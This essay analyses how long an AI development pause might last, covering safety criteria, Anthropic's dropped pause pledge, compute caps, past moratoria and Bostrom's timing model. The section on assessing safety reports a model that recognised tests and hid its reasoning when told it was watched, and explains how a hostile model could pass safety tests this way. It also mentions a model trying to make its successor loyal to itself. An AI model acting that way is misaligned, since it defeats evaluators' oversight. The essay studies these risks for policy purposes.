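In this invented example, making the next generation of AI safe takes two years if the problem is easy, five if it is moderately hard and 14 if it is very hard. Each case is equally likely, so the average is seven years. The table compares a seven-year pause with three conditional ones. Under the weak criterion, companies learn to pass the safety test after two years, whether or not their AI is safe. Under the unmeetable criterion, governments give up and end the pause after ten years.

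| What ends the halt | Years if easy, moderate, hard | Average length | Problem solved in time if |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | 7, 7, 7 | 7 years | Easy or moderate |
| A sound criterion | 2, 5, 14 | 7 years | Easy, moderate or hard |
| A weak criterion | 2, 2, 2 | 2 years | Easy |
| An unmeetable criterion | 10, 10, 10 | 10 years | Easy or moderate |

On average, a halt under the sound criterion lasts no longer than one with the fixed date. The fixed-date halt lasts five years too long if the problem is easy and two years too long if it is moderate, but ends seven years too early if it is hard. The sound criterion removes those seven extra years from the easy and moderate cases and adds them to the hard one.

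The halt with an unmeetable criterion lasts three years longer than the one with a fixed end date and achieves nothing more. Governments might also lose patience with a sound criterion. If they gave up after ten years, AI development would resume before anyone had solved the hard problem, but the halt would last only 5.7 years on average, and researchers would still solve the other two problems.

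A criterion can be easy to measure and still be too lax or too strict. The AI Futures Project's example of a risk limit lets each company run a 1% risk of an AI takeover every month. In its original proposal, the group compares this with American aviation rules, which allow at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. The AI limit allows about 14,000 times as much risk per hour, and the accident would be far worse. Yet the group thinks companies might find even 1% extremely difficult to meet when AI is changing so fast. A halt that lasted until AI was as safe as flying could therefore go on indefinitely.

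### What research is worth under each kind of halt

If more money doubles the speed of safety research, the three problems take one year, two and a half years and seven years. With the fixed end date, the pause is as long as before, but researchers solve the hard problem just in time, so the chance of being ready rises from two in three to certainty.

Under the sound criterion, people would have been ready by the end of the halt even without the extra research. The research shortens the average halt from seven years to three and a half, so they get the benefits of safe AI sooner. Under the weak criterion, the extra research achieves nothing if companies still need two years to learn how to pass the test, because the moderate problem now takes two and a half years to solve and the halt ends six months too early.

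Better measurement would help much more in that case. If researchers replaced the weak test with a sound one, the chance of being ready would rise from one in three to 100%, although the halt would last five years longer on average. Better measurement can also shorten a halt. If the criterion couldn't be met, people who had solved the easy problem would wait another eight years because nobody could confirm the solution.

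Small improvements in safety research matter more when a halt ends on a sound safety criterion than when it ends on a fixed date. If research goes 10% faster, a halt with such a criterion ends about two months sooner when the problem is easy and 15 months sooner when it is hard. With a seven-year pause, the same improvement makes no difference in this example, because the hard problem still takes nearly 13 years. But if governments would abandon the criterion after some years, research again affects whether people are ready when the halt ends. The sooner governments would abandon it, the more the halt resembles one with a fixed date.

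A sound criterion could help slow research the most, but only if it requires such research. In Soares's model, the halt would last at least 25 years, because the slowest steps take that long. But if assessors accepted evidence that tight security could contain the AI, the halt might end long before the theorists finished. A company that wants to resume will fund whatever satisfies the assessors soonest. The AI Futures Project admits that its risk limit has this weakness. The limit would reward companies for keeping risk low in the near future, and might give them too little reason to pay for long-run alignment research.

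### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic made a pledge of this kind in 2023. Its Responsible Scaling Policy defined levels of AI capability and the safeguards each level would need to keep risk acceptable, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. If Anthropic couldn't provide the safeguards in time, it would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", in the original wording quoted by PC Gamer. The company could always revise the policy, and had said it might do so if its competitors made no similar commitments.

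Anthropic (2026), reviewing the policy's first two and a half years, says the requirements for its third safety level led the company to develop better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic put that level's safeguards into effect in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the policy's first version. But Anthropic left the higher levels largely undefined because it did not yet know what safeguards more capable models would need.

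In February 2026 it dropped the pledge. It told Business Insider that competition had become fiercer and the industry lacked effective regulation, Firstpost reported. In its own account, it also described two problems with the condition itself.

The first was that Anthropic often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are already available. Judging whether AI could automate AI research was no easier. When Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross that threshold, it conceded that the assessment was more subjective than it would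 like.

The second problem was that perhaps no company acting alone could meet the conditions for resuming. The strictest security standard defined by the research organisation RAND is meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers. RAND calls meeting it "currently not possible" and thinks it will probably require help from national security agencies. A company that had promised to pause until it met such a standard could have stayed paused indefinitely while its rivals carried on. Anthropic says it could have defined the higher safeguards to be easy to achieve, but that this would have defeated the purpose of the policy. It gave up the criterion rather than keep one it could not meet or set a weak one.

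Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) also argues that a lone pause could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The argument suits a company that would rather not stop, and Anthropic acknowledges that the situation it describes has not yet arisen. Still, it is hard to dismiss, because a company that pauses alone gains no more time than its lead over its rivals.

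Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It promises to follow the industry recommendations only when it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. It thinks a developer should make a "strong argument" that its AI will not, for instance, carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. Such arguments would replace fixed safety levels. Anthropic thinks outside bodies should eventually decide which arguments are good enough. For now it publishes a risk report every three to six months, and outside experts review some of these reports.

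The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic has replaced hard commitments with arguments that need only seem reasonable to Anthropic. The objection is largely fair, because outside reviewers can criticise the company's reasoning but can't make it stop. Anthropic clarified in April that it can still pause whenever it sees fit, and it has since paused, but a pause of that kind has no criterion that others could hold the company to.

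OpenAI's conditions also depend on its rivals. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) notes that since 2025 OpenAI has reserved the right to relax its safety requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them. One careless company could therefore lower the standard for the others.

### Whether anyone can tell that the criterion is met

Assessors have struggled to judge the newest models. According to 80,000 Hours, safety testers found that OpenAI's Astra detected about half the time that it was being tested. When they told it that someone was reading its written reasoning, it wrote down much less reasoning. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

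Passing a safety test is weaker evidence that a model is safe if a hostile model can notice the test and behave well. Suppose assessors think there is a 20% chance that a model is secretly hostile. A safe model always passes their test. A hostile one passes if it notices the test, which happens half the time, and fails otherwise. If the model passes, the chance that it is hostile falls only to 11%. Passing five such tests would bring it below 1%, but only if a hostile model that noticed one test were no more likely to notice the others. A hostile model that recognised all five tests by the same signs would pass them all, so five passes might be hardly more reassuring than one.

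During a halt, assessors would have time for slower studies. Anthropic's laboratory studies came too late because newer models overtook them. If development has stopped, a study can take two years and still cover the strongest model in existence. It is therefore easier to be careful about ending a halt than about starting one, because the decision to start has to rely on tests quick enough to keep up with development. Slower studies would not stop models from recognising tests, but researchers would have more time to work on that problem.

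### Letting governments decide

A government could apply the same condition to every company, which would remove Anthropic's main reason for not keeping its pledge. In November 2026 Amodei proposed letting the government block a model's release, training or internal use if the risk to the public is unacceptable. He wants a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Companies would have to assess the risks from misalignment, poor monitoring and weak security each time they started training a new frontier model or using one internally.

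Lifland, replying for the AI Futures Project, supports this power. He expects disputes over the decisions because nobody knows how to assess such risks well, but he would still rather have a government make those decisions than trust companies to weigh the public's interest against their own.

The length of such a halt would depend on what the government counted as an unacceptable risk. Amodei opposes a general pause, but he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That is a very demanding condition for a pause, since many people doubt that AI is safe to build now but think it can be made safe eventually.

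### The case against relying on safety cases

Under safety-case-based pacing, a company stops development whenever outside auditors find its safety case for a model unconvincing, and resumes once it has dealt with their concerns (Westover 2026, *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*).

His main objection is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to rely on judgements with no principled basis while companies pressed them to approve. He expects companies to continue much as before, but with official approval. Vague standards would also let a government favour one company over another. He also mentions the opposite danger, that auditors might hold companies back so long that an adversary builds powerful AI first.

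Westover thinks it would be a mistake to rely on safety cases even if companies could know for certain whether releasing a model would cause direct harm. Hackers could steal an unreleased dangerous model or the methods for making one. Rivals would also struggle to believe a company's promise to stop later, and a surprise pause would leave little time to negotiate an international agreement. Companies may even run fewer tests that might reveal dangers, because a bad result could stop their work.

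The point about theft is a weaker objection to Amodei's proposal, because the proposal covers training and internal use and requires companies to assess their security. The point about tests is harder to answer. A regulator could require particular tests, but a company usually knows best where its model is likely to misbehave and would have good reason to avoid testing there.

### Caps on computing power for research

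Westover would limit AI research now, without waiting for better risk assessment. One of his options would cap the computing power companies use for it at 10% of what they use for all purposes at the end of 2026. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) describe how a similar cap could work. Each company would log every job on its chips, classify it by purpose and publish the totals, and an independent auditor would check them. In their illustration, a company cuts the share of its computing power that goes to making AI more capable from 64% to 19%. Most of the freed computing power goes to customers, whose share rises from 19% to 51%, while the share for research that doesn't advance capabilities rises from 4% to 11%.

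Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the period of very fast, AI-driven progress by a year. They think this is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use the year to set up something more lasting.

Auditors can count chip-hours more easily than they can estimate the chance of a catastrophe. The same limit can apply to every company, and corruption would be easier to prove. But somebody still has to judge which work makes AI more capable. Larsen and Dean count any work that does, even if it also makes AI safer, and they admit that many cases are borderline. Like MIRI's ban, the cap could therefore restrict much practical alignment research. But misclassifying one experiment does much less harm than approving a dangerous model.

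The AI Futures Project suggested a way round this in August. Companies would have to spend a minimum share of their computing power on safety research, starting at perhaps 5% and rising to 25%, and publish the results and nearly all the code. A company that secretly used this share to improve its products would pay the whole cost and give the benefits to its competitors, so auditors would not have to decide what counts as safety research. But companies might keep their best methods out of the experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the research less relevant to their newest models.

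### The case for safety cases

A cap on computing power doesn't reward a company for choosing a safer method. Suppose one way of building AI is much safer than another but needs ten times as much computing power. A company under a cap has even less computing power to spare, so it would probably choose the one that needs less. A limit on risk could allow the company to continue only if it used the safer method, as the AI Futures Project argued in August. It would also give companies a reason to pay for expensive monitoring and to avoid training methods that teach a model to hide its reasoning.

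The two approaches also differ when something goes wrong. If a company catches a model trying to make its successor loyal to that model instead of to people, a cap merely keeps development as slow as before. If a safety case is required, the company would have to withdraw the model until it had fixed the problem, because its safety case would no longer be convincing.

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, raises a different doubt about caps, which is that cutting capability research may add little once a company moves computing power from customers to safety research. In his model, a company divides its computing power between making AI more capable, safety research and customers. If full-speed development has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, moving computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, lowers that chance to 51% without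 delaying AI. The best rule he tested that also cuts capability research lowers it by less than one further percentage point. If the starting risk is 25%, the shift lowers it to 14%, and also cutting capability research lowers it by less than one more point.

This suggests that it matters a lot whether the freed computing power goes to safety, and in Larsen and Dean's illustration most of it goes to customers. But Gan's figures rest on his main assumptions, under which more chips produce more safety knowledge. Research whose steps must happen one after another would benefit less from extra chips and more from delay. So someone who thinks alignment depends on theory can't use this comparison to settle whether a slowdown is worthwhile.

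Westover's article and the AI Futures Project's August proposal differ less than the article's title suggests. Both would start with simple limits and use better risk assessment to guide later decisions. A cap has no built-in safety criterion, so somebody will eventually have to decide whether to raise it, and that decision will require the same judgement about risk that Westover doesn't trust today. If governments impose a one-year cap, research on how to measure safety is therefore among the most useful work to do during that year.

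## How long a slowdown is likely to last

Most of the lengths discussed so far are ones people have asked for. An actual slowdown could collapse years before its designers intended, or continue long after they expected to lift it. Researchers choosing projects need to know roughly how likely each outcome is.

### A constant chance of ending

If a slowdown has the same chance, h, of ending each year, its average length is 1/h years, which is two years if h is 50% and ten years if h is 10%. The chance that it lasts more than n years is (1 − h)ⁿ.

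| Yearly chance of ending | Average length | Survives 2 years | Survives 5 years | Survives 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 years | 25% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 5 years | 64% | 33% | 11% |
| 10% | 10 years | 81% | 59% | 35% |
| 5% | 20 years | 90% | 77% | 60% |

If slowdowns last ten years on average, any one slowdown has only a 35% chance of lasting that long, because a few very long ones pull the average up.

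Nobody knows h, the yearly chance that an AI slowdown ends, so each year a slowdown lasts is evidence that h is low and that the slowdown will last longer. Suppose h is equally likely to be 50% or 10%. At the start, the slowdown has a 30% chance of ending within a year, and its expected length is six years. If it survives five years, h is very probably 10%, since only 3% of slowdowns with the higher rate last that long. The chance that it ends in the sixth year is then 12%, and the expected time left is 9.6 years. If people knew h, the slowdown's age would not change their forecast. With h at 10%, for example, the expected time left would be ten years both at the start and after the fifth year.

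The Lindy effect is the tendency of things that have lasted to go on lasting. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) shows that it can arise purely from uncertainty about h, the chance that the slowdown ends in any given year. If every value of h from 0 to 100% is equally likely at first, then after the slowdown has lasted n years, the chance that it ends in the next year is 1/(n + 2). That is a half at the start, a third after one year and a tenth after eight. The chance falls even if the slowdown has not become any stronger, because each year it lasts is evidence that it was probably stable all along. This is little help to anyone starting a ten-year research programme, who has to decide in the first year, when people know least about h.

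Ord finds that the effect can survive if the chance of ending rises gradually, but not if it rises exponentially. The chance of an AI slowdown ending could rise exponentially, because better training methods make cheating exponentially cheaper. If the yearly chance started at 5% and doubled every two years, the slowdown would have about an even chance of lasting five years and almost no chance of lasting ten.

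### Three earlier moratoria

In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment that joined DNA from different sources. They set no end date, but asked scientists to wait until they had evaluated the dangers better or found ways to stop the molecules from spreading. The Asilomar conference's guidelines let most of the research resume from February 1975. The US National Institutes of Health issued official guidelines in July 1976, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The moratorium therefore lasted either seven months or two years, depending on which guidelines count as its end.

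In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for gain-of-function experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It lifted the pause three years and two months later, in December 2017, when it had a new framework for reviewing such experiments.

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had all stopped testing nuclear weapons by early November 1958, while they negotiated a ban. The Soviet Union resumed on 1 September 1961, after two years and ten months, and the United States followed two weeks later.

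With seven months for the DNA moratorium, the average is 26 months, which corresponds to a yearly chance of ending of about 46%. But three cases are weak evidence. Even if they were a random sample of moratoria with a constant chance of ending, the true average could plausibly be anything from 11 months to nearly 11 years. They are not a random sample, because all three have ended. A fair list would include the bans on cloning humans and on editing the genes of human embryos, which many countries still have. Also, none of the three held back an industry as large as AI.

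Formal treaties have often lasted longer. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveys eight international agreements or pairs of agreements. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited warships for about 14 years, until Japan ended it. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 lasted 30 years, until the United States withdrew. But governments wanted these treaties enough to negotiate and ratify them, and an AI treaty would probably require governments to give up much larger economic gains.

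### What other countries do

A slowdown can end in several ways, and each one shortens the time it is likely to last. In a hypothetical example, a slowdown has a 5% chance each year of ending because somebody cheats, 5% because its limits stop working, and 10% because governments lose interest. Its total yearly chance of ending is about 19%, so it lasts a little over five years on average. Eliminating cheating would raise the average to just under seven years, and halving the risk that governments lose interest would raise it slightly more.

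A country that suspects its rival of cheating has a reason to cheat too, as in Carlsmith's account of the AI race. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* argues that Washington probably wouldn't accept a freeze unless it could confirm that Beijing was observing it, and that Beijing probably wouldn't pause while American companies were ahead.

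A country outside an agreement can also cause it to end. When the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, President George W. Bush cited the threat of missile attacks by terrorists and rogue states, none of which were parties to it. Finke imagines a similar case for AI, in which a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit. He would let members withdraw after four months' notice, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months. Scher and colleagues want 12 months' notice. A shorter period helps members stay ahead of an outsider, but leaves less time to persuade a government not to withdraw. If no outside country could realistically build frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

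### Limits that protect less each year

Better methods for building AI weaken a limit on computing power even if every country obeys it, and they let a secret project manage with fewer chips.

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide enforcement into three tasks: preventing misuse of the chips inspectors monitor, tracking new chips, and finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first. The other two tasks concern chips inspectors already know about, and only a few companies can make new ones.

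The table combines their account of what inspectors could see with a hypothetical starting point, in which a dangerous training run needs 100,000 chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100. The last two columns show how soon a smaller facility could do the same work. One is based on the earlier estimate that the computation needed halves every eight months, and the other on a rate one-tenth as fast.

| Chips in a hidden facility | Power use | What is visible from outside | Enough after, at the usual rate | Enough after, at a tenth of that rate |
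|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Large cooling equipment on a small building | 2.2 years | 22 years |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Cooling units like those of hospitals and hotels | 4.4 years | 44 years |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Nothing distinctive, since it fits in a 12-metre container | 6.6 years | 66 years |

Satellites can find most facilities in the top row if nobody has disguised them. In one test, a program that searched satellite images for data centres found every one above 10 megawatts and missed every one below. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that their 10,000-chip figure comes from this test alone, and that intelligence agencies may detect more. But a government that hides its data centres could also make them harder to find, and Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out secret facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

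If inspectors track every new chip, they need to search for hidden ones only when the agreement begins. That first count could therefore do more to prolong a slowdown than anything inspectors do later. Any chips it misses become more dangerous every year. A full count would be difficult. Researchers at Epoch AI have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think many of the rest could be traced too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for.

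### Breakout time

A September 2026 proposal would set limits by breakout time, the time a skilled, well-funded team would need to get from what the rules allow to something gravely dangerous. The idea comes from the nuclear agreement with Iran, which aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from a bomb.

Most proposals cover only whether a given model is dangerous, but this one also covers how quickly somebody could turn it into a dangerous one. AI helps to build better AI, so the last fifth of the way to a dangerous system takes less time than the fifth before it. A model that is 80% of the way there might be harmless in itself, yet a rogue project that started from it could finish before anyone noticed.

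The proposed breakout time is at least two to three years. Governments might need about a year of that to respond to a violation, and the rest is a margin for error because the estimates are so uncertain. Regulators could lengthen the breakout time by lowering the limit on how capable models can be or on how many chips each developer can have. If someone published a more efficient training method, regulators would tighten one of these limits to compensate.

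Suppose the breakout time is three years and shrinks in proportion to the computation that training requires. If that computation halves every eight months, the breakout time falls to one year after 13 months. If the computation falls at a tenth of that rate, the same drop takes over ten years. So even this kind of limit needs either frequent tightening or strict controls on research into better training methods.

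Starting such a regime would also be hard. The author thinks AI systems may be only one to two years away from improving themselves without human help, so the breakout time is already too short. He would be inclined to destroy the weights of the strongest models, including GPT-6. But published models, which he estimates are six to eight months behind the best private ones, cannot be recalled. Governments would be asking companies to give up products that people already use, based on a forecast that nobody can test safely.

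A breakout rule removes the technical risk that limits will lose their effect over time, but it creates a political risk because governments have to keep agreeing to tighten them. The Iran agreement didn't solve that problem. The United States left it in 2018, for reasons the author considers largely unrelated to the agreement's breakout rule.

### When governments lose interest

A change of government can end a slowdown even if nobody cheats and the limits still work. The United States left the Paris climate agreement as soon as the rules allowed, soon rejoined, and four years later gave notice again. The agreement continued because more than 190 other parties stayed in, but a slowdown that depended on the United States and China couldn't survive the loss of either. If each American presidential election had a one-in-three chance of producing a government that left, a slowdown would have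 about a 30% chance of surviving three elections. Researchers would have some warning, because the danger would be concentrated around elections, whose dates are known.

Finke points out that if an agreement has an end date, AI companies that expect it to lapse could use its last months to prepare for larger training runs. The agreement's supporters and opponents would also know when to put pressure on governments.

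### What could keep a slowdown going

A company whose approved model faces no new competition might gain from keeping a slowdown in place, and so might a country that expects to lose the AI race once it restarts. Finke warns that people could work to preserve an agreement even after AI had become safe to build. For example, if governments agreed to relax the limits after a period without serious AI accidents, somebody could cause an accident on purpose. If ending the agreement required a particular country to join a global AI project, that country could keep the agreement in force by refusing.

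As with the Statement on Superintelligence, fear of losing jobs could keep the public in favour of a slowdown even after AI was safe to build. Governments could also be reluctant to lift a pause if there were a large overhang, because people would expect AI capabilities to jump suddenly when the pause ended.

Disagreement about when AI is safe enough could prolong a slowdown more than anything else. None of the treaties in Finke's survey includes a condition for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose. They mostly set out how a dissatisfied member can leave. An AI agreement would need such a condition, but the available tests of safety are poor. In one experiment that Finke describes, testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the test to the public, several people succeeded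 on all ten within five days. If governments had used the first result as the condition for ending a slowdown, they would have ended it too early. But if such failures led them to distrust every test, they might never end it.

If countries disagree about whether to continue a slowdown, how long it lasts depends on the agreement's default. The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose continues unless the United States and China agree to end it. Finke proposes a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would work out conditions for relaxing the limits. If the members couldn't agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end, so it would last at most seven years without a consensus, whether or not AI was safe by then. Theorists and people working on human enhancement would be better off under Scher and colleagues' default, but a government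 that feared getting stuck in an agreement might sign only one like Finke's.

### Barnett's estimate

In 2023 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett estimated a 10–50% chance that legal restrictions with no fixed, predictable end would hold back the spread of advanced AI for more than ten years after it would otherwise have arrived. He defined advanced AI as systems that can cheaply do nearly all human intellectual work. He opposed such a delay and gave the estimate as a warning.

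He described three ways it could happen. Governments could ban advanced AI outright, as many have banned human cloning. They could keep extending a temporary pause. Germany's 2011 moratorium on nuclear power was meant to last three months but became part of a permanent phase-out. Or they could regulate AI so strictly that hardly anyone could build it. Like Alexander, he gave American nuclear power as an example.

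Barnett expected governments to extend a temporary pause by default, because he saw no way to prove that a new AI system is safe. An AI might hide its intentions even under close examination, so developers might be unable to meet a strict standard of proof for decades. He also thought opinion was moving towards stricter rules and would continue to do so as AI improved.

His historical evidence is mixed. He counts the 1958 halt to nuclear testing as a moratorium that became permanent, because a 1963 treaty banned tests above ground. But the halt had broken down in 1961, and the treaty still allowed tests underground. This suggests that a pause can collapse and a narrower ban can follow, which would be of limited use to researchers counting on an unbroken delay.

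Barnett's own argument about enforcement is also a reason to doubt that a delay would be long. He estimated that the price of computing power halves every two to three years, so even if a ban made chips 11 times as expensive, prices could return to their original level in about a decade. He thought that sustaining a ban for more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state. Zach Stein-Perlman replied that people and governments would almost certainly rather end a pause than accept a police state. If so, the difficulty of enforcement is mainly a reason to expect a shorter pause. Another reader expected developers to move to the countries with the weakest rules, until other governments felt they had to lift their own restrictions to compete. Barnett answered that he had only called an indefinite pause plausible and had not claimed it was very likely.

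Other readers thought a ban could last without a police state. One suggested that strong social norms and control over the chip supply might be enough. Another compared AI to human cloning, which remains taboo although it could be profitable. Barnett agreed that a taboo lasting decades was possible, but pointed out that companies were already trying hard to build advanced AI, that anyone could copy a system once it existed, and that few people found AI disgusting.

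Astral Codex Ten reports that participants in the 2023 debate about pausing AI couldn't agree on what a pause was. David Manheim questioned the idea of an indefinite pause. He wanted permanent restrictions on systems that hadn't been shown to be safe, but would let experts approve particular kinds of AI as research advanced. Under his rules, the restrictions could last forever but delay advanced AI by only a few years, so forecasters have to specify which duration they are predicting.

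Barnett's range is too wide to plan around, and it combines the chance that governments act at all with how long their restrictions last. If there were an even chance of serious restrictions, his lower figure would imply a one-in-five chance that the restrictions, if imposed, would cause a ten-year delay. If the delay lasted as long as the restrictions, they would have about a 15% chance of ending each year. Under the same assumptions, his upper figure would require the restrictions to be certain to last ten years. The lower end therefore fits the history of moratoria and treaties better, though that history is weak evidence.

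### A newer guess

Bayesian Investor's *Financial Costs of an AI Pause* (2026) analyses a much shorter slowdown. In its scenario, an international agency limits AI development from the beginning of 2028, slowing progress to a fifth of its normal speed. During that year, people expect significant development to resume in 2030. The scenario is meant for working out the effects on investors, so the two years are assumed, and no probability is given for them.

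*Financial Costs of an AI Pause* predicts that the start and end of the pause in its scenario would be messy compromises between people with different goals. Two years probably wouldn't be enough to solve alignment, according to the paper, but it doesn't predict a consensus for waiting until somebody has. People in 2028 would also have little confidence that governments would allow full speed again in 2030. Researchers might therefore get more time than the official dates suggested, but they couldn't count on it.

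During a two-year pause at a fifth of the normal speed, developers make about five months' worth of normal progress, so the pause delays powerful AI by roughly 1.6 years if they don't catch up afterwards. In the earlier example, where powerful AI is three years away, that delay would raise the two-year agenda's chance of finishing in time by about 16 percentage points and the ten-year agenda's by about 10.

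## When waiting longer stops being worth it

People who might have benefited from safer AI die while we wait for it. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) calculates when this loss of life outweighs the extra safety. In most of his calculations, the best wait is only months or a few years. This shocked some readers, because his 2014 book *Superintelligence* did a lot to make people take the dangers of AI seriously.

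Bostrom considers only the interests of people alive now, and he sets aside what he calls arcane matters, such as the moral status of digital minds. He doesn't claim this is the right standpoint overall. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. If the patient waits, a better surgeon may become available, but the patient may die first.

### The human cost of delay

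About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If superintelligence could prevent all these deaths, delaying it by a year would mean 62 million people die who could have been saved, roughly 0.75% of the world's population. Lowering the chance that AI kills everyone by one percentage point saves about 80 million lives on average. So if only present lives count, a year's delay is worthwhile when it lowers that risk by at least about three-quarters of a percentage point. Carlsmith's threshold of about 1 point comes from much the same calculation.

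The number of lives lost to a pause depends on how long it delays superintelligence, not on how long the pause lasts. A six-month pause that delays superintelligence by one month loses about 5 million lives, not the 31 million that a six-month delay would lose. The expected loss is also smaller if superintelligence might have killed everyone anyway, and a 50% chance of that halves it.

### Launching now or never

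In Bostrom's simplest model, people either launch superintelligence immediately or never. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left, since life expectancy at birth is roughly 73 and the median age is a little over 30. He assumes that with superintelligence, medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. People would then live another 1,400 years on average.

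If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone, life expectancy after it is (1 − x) × 1,400 years. That is more than 40 years if x is below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, x would have to be below 33%.

One reader pointed out that the same calculation would favour killing 97% of people so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. Bostrom replied that he had never called a 97% risk acceptable. The model shows only when average life expectancy rises, and does not account for other considerations, such as how fairly the extra years are shared.

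The 97% limit also depends on counting a year of life in the distant future as much as a year of life soon. If each year counts 3% less than the one before, 1,400 years count as about 33, and the 40 years people already expect count as about 18. The limit then falls to 44%.

### How long to wait

People can also launch later, when research has made superintelligence safer. The following rule is a simplified version of Bostrom's timing model. Suppose the risk that a launch kills everyone starts at p and falls at a rate k, so that with k = 0.1 roughly a tenth of the remaining risk disappears each year. Meanwhile, people die of other causes at a rate m. A person's chance of living to see a safe launch after t years is

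e^(−mt) × (1 − pe^(−kt)).

A person's chance of survival is the chance of living through the wait multiplied by the chance that the launch is safe. Suppose the launch risk starts at p and falls exponentially at rate k, and a fraction m of people die each year. When the risk has fallen to q, another year of waiting lowers it by about kq, but about m(1 − q) of people die that year who would have lived through a safe launch. These are equal when q = m/(m + k), so the best time to launch is when the risk falls to that level. The wait is ln(p(m + k)/m)/k years, or zero if the risk starts at or below that level.

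The table uses a starting risk of 50% and Bostrom's death rate of 2.5% a year, which is one divided by 40 years.

| Rate of safety progress, k | Launch once risk is down to | Wait | Chance of living to a safe launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 56% | None | 50% |
| 0.1 | 20% | 9.2 years | 64% |
| 0.3 | 7.7% | 6.2 years | 79% |
| 1 | 2.4% | 3.0 years | 90% |

The best wait is short when progress is either very slow or very fast. In the top row, a year of waiting removes one percentage point of risk but adds 1.25 points in deaths, so it isn't worth it. In the bottom row, research removes nearly all the risk within three years, so waiting longer gains little. The best wait is longest between these extremes, at slightly over nine years when k is about 0.085.

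Bostrom maximises the number of years people can expect to live, including the years before the launch. This makes waiting a little more attractive, so the right level of risk for a launch becomes (m − n)/(m + k), where n is the death rate afterwards. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* includes these waits:

| Fall in risk per year | 5% starting risk | 20% starting risk | 50% starting risk | 80% starting risk | 95% starting risk |
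|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

(The paper prints 14.3 years in the top right cell, but a reader noticed that Bostrom's formula gives 31.4.)

The simplified rule gives a wait of 9.1 years, close to Bostrom's 9.4. Launching after 9.4 years would still carry a 19% chance of killing everyone.

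Bostrom then adds three complications, one at a time. These are the resulting waits for a starting risk of 50%:

| Assumptions | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All years of life count equally | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| Each later year counts 3% less | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
| Life after the launch is also twice as good | None | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |
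| Extra years also matter less to people who already have many | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |

The best length of wait hardly depends on the model's other assumptions if safety progress is fast. But with slow progress it can be anywhere from zero to 29 years depending on those assumptions, so the model is little help to people who expect alignment to take decades.

### Which losses count

Bostrom's model uses an annual death rate of 2.5%, which is too high for short delays. It matches a remaining life expectancy of 40 years, but most people alive today are far from old age, so deaths will be much more frequent in 30 years' time than over the next ten years. At 2.5% a year, 22% of people would die within ten years, compared with about 7% at today's actual rate of 0.75%, or slightly more as the population aged. The model therefore overstates deaths during a short delay roughly threefold.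 For a starting risk of 50% and k = 0.1, the simplified rule gives a wait of 17 years instead of nine if the death rate is 1%, which makes some allowance for ageing.

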